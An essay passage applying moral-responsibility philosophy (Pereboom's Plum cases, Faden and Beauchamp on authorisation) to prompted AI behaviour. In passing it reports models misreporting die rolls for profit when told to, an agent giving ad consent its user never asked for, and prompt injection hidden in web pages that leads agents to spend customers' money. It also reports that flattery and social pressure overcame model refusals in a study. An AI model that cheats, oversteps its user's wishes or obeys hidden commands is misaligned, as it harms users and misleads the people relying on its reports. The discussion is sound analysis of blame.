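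The view that a prompt only specifies a task has trouble explaining why social pressure works. If that view were right, flattery or a mention of what everyone else does should not affect whether a model carries out the same task. In the Meincke study, such appeals did affect it. They overcame a tendency to refuse, though it may be wrong to call that tendency a will. A defender of the view might answer that the appeals changed the task by changing its context. That is plausible for a claim to be a doctor, which could make a question about drugs legitimate, but not for a compliment.

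### The maker's hand

Training determines which prompts work on a language model, and upbringing does something similar for people. Milgram's experimenter could rely on the years parents and teachers had spent teaching the participants to cooperate with experts. But many people with different purposes help raise a child, and the child can argue with them. A developer, by contrast, decides what to reward in a model and can do so with particular prompts in mind.

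Philosophers have used imaginary cases to ask whether such shaping removes responsibility. The best known are Derk Pereboom's, in which a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they program him at the beginning of his life and then leave him alone. In the third, strict training by his family and community makes him selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine everything. Plum does not seem responsible in the first case. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum does not deserve blame either.

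As Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks direct manipulation differs from design at the start of a life in a way that matters for responsibility. On this view, if Plum is directly manipulated, the mechanism behind the act is not Plum's own, but a person whom others designed can still grow into someone responsible. Other philosophers think any intentional manipulation rules out responsibility, which would also excuse the programmed Plum, but not the ordinary Plum.

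Training resembles design at the start of a life, because it normally ends before users prompt the model. The experiment that altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B resembles direct manipulation. An ordinary prompt works through what the model has already learned. If models could be responsible for anything, Fischer's distinction would therefore count an ordinary prompted act as the model's own, but not an act that researchers produced by altering its internal activity.

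The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reprogramming all or most of someone's mental states *global manipulation*, which is usually thought to destroy free will. Training a language model differs from brainwashing a person because an untrained model has no existing values to override, although training may look like an extreme example of global manipulation since it shapes nearly all of the model's dispositions.

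The analogy with Plum also does not hold for taking responsibility. A model can write "I take full responsibility", but it has learned from human text what people say after a mistake, so the sentence is weak evidence that it sees itself as a fair target of blame. The online essay *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that until language models appeared, people had no reason to separate the ability to reason from the ability to answer for one's acts. One reader replied that a model cannot make amends or suffer a penalty, and does not persist as a coherent thing. Developers can retrain a model that has done harm, but retraining is more like repair than punishment.

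### Who answers for a prompted act

When one person prompts another to act, the two often share responsibility. RTLM listeners who took part in killings were responsible for them, and the people who ran the station were responsible for urging them on. An international tribunal convicted one of its founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, of incitement to genocide.

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, another chapter of their book, Faden and Beauchamp explain how an instruction can make the person who gives it responsible for the act. Authorising an act means giving someone else the right to carry it out and taking on responsibility for it. Depending on the circumstances, the two people share responsibility for the consequences or the person who gave permission bears all of it, as long as the other acts with proper care. Merely going along with an act does not authorise it, so a patient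 who submits to a doctor's order, as a child submits to a school principal's spanking, has not authorised the treatment.

By this standard, a user who tells a model to misreport die rolls has authorised the cheating and is responsible for it. Unlike an employee, a model cannot share the responsibility, so whatever the user does not bear falls on the developer, who trained the model to comply, and on any business that deployed it without suitable limits. Vague instructions are a weak excuse, because people can authorise a broad range of actions as well as a specific one. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' study who turned the dial towards profit could presumably foresee that the program would misreport rolls to make it.

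The situation is different when an agent does something its user never asked for, like the one in Tang and colleagues' example that ticked a box consenting to personalised advertising. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* distinguishes genuine authorisation from *effective consent*, which only needs to satisfy an institution's rules. In one example, a 19-year-old decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her twin sister. She has genuinely authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect because the age of consent to surgery in her state is 21. The agent's tick, by contrast, may count as effective consent under the website's rules even though the user neither understood nor intended it. A company that words the question so that agents will misread it deserves more blame than the user.

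An attacker who hides a command in a web page has no right to spend the customer's money and so cannot pass that right to the agent. The attacker is responsible for the theft. But a business that lets an agent make payments knows that some hidden commands will get through, and may be negligent if it does not require the customer's approval for unusual purchases.

Sometimes a cue influences a model although nobody intended it to. If a stray phrase in a patient's notes changes a model's recommendation, the nurse who wrote it has not manipulated anyone or authorised the change. The hospital may still be at fault, because published tests have shown that irrelevant wording can change a model's answers. The hospital could have checked for this by running the same notes through the model in several wordings and asking a doctor to review any case where the recommendations differed.
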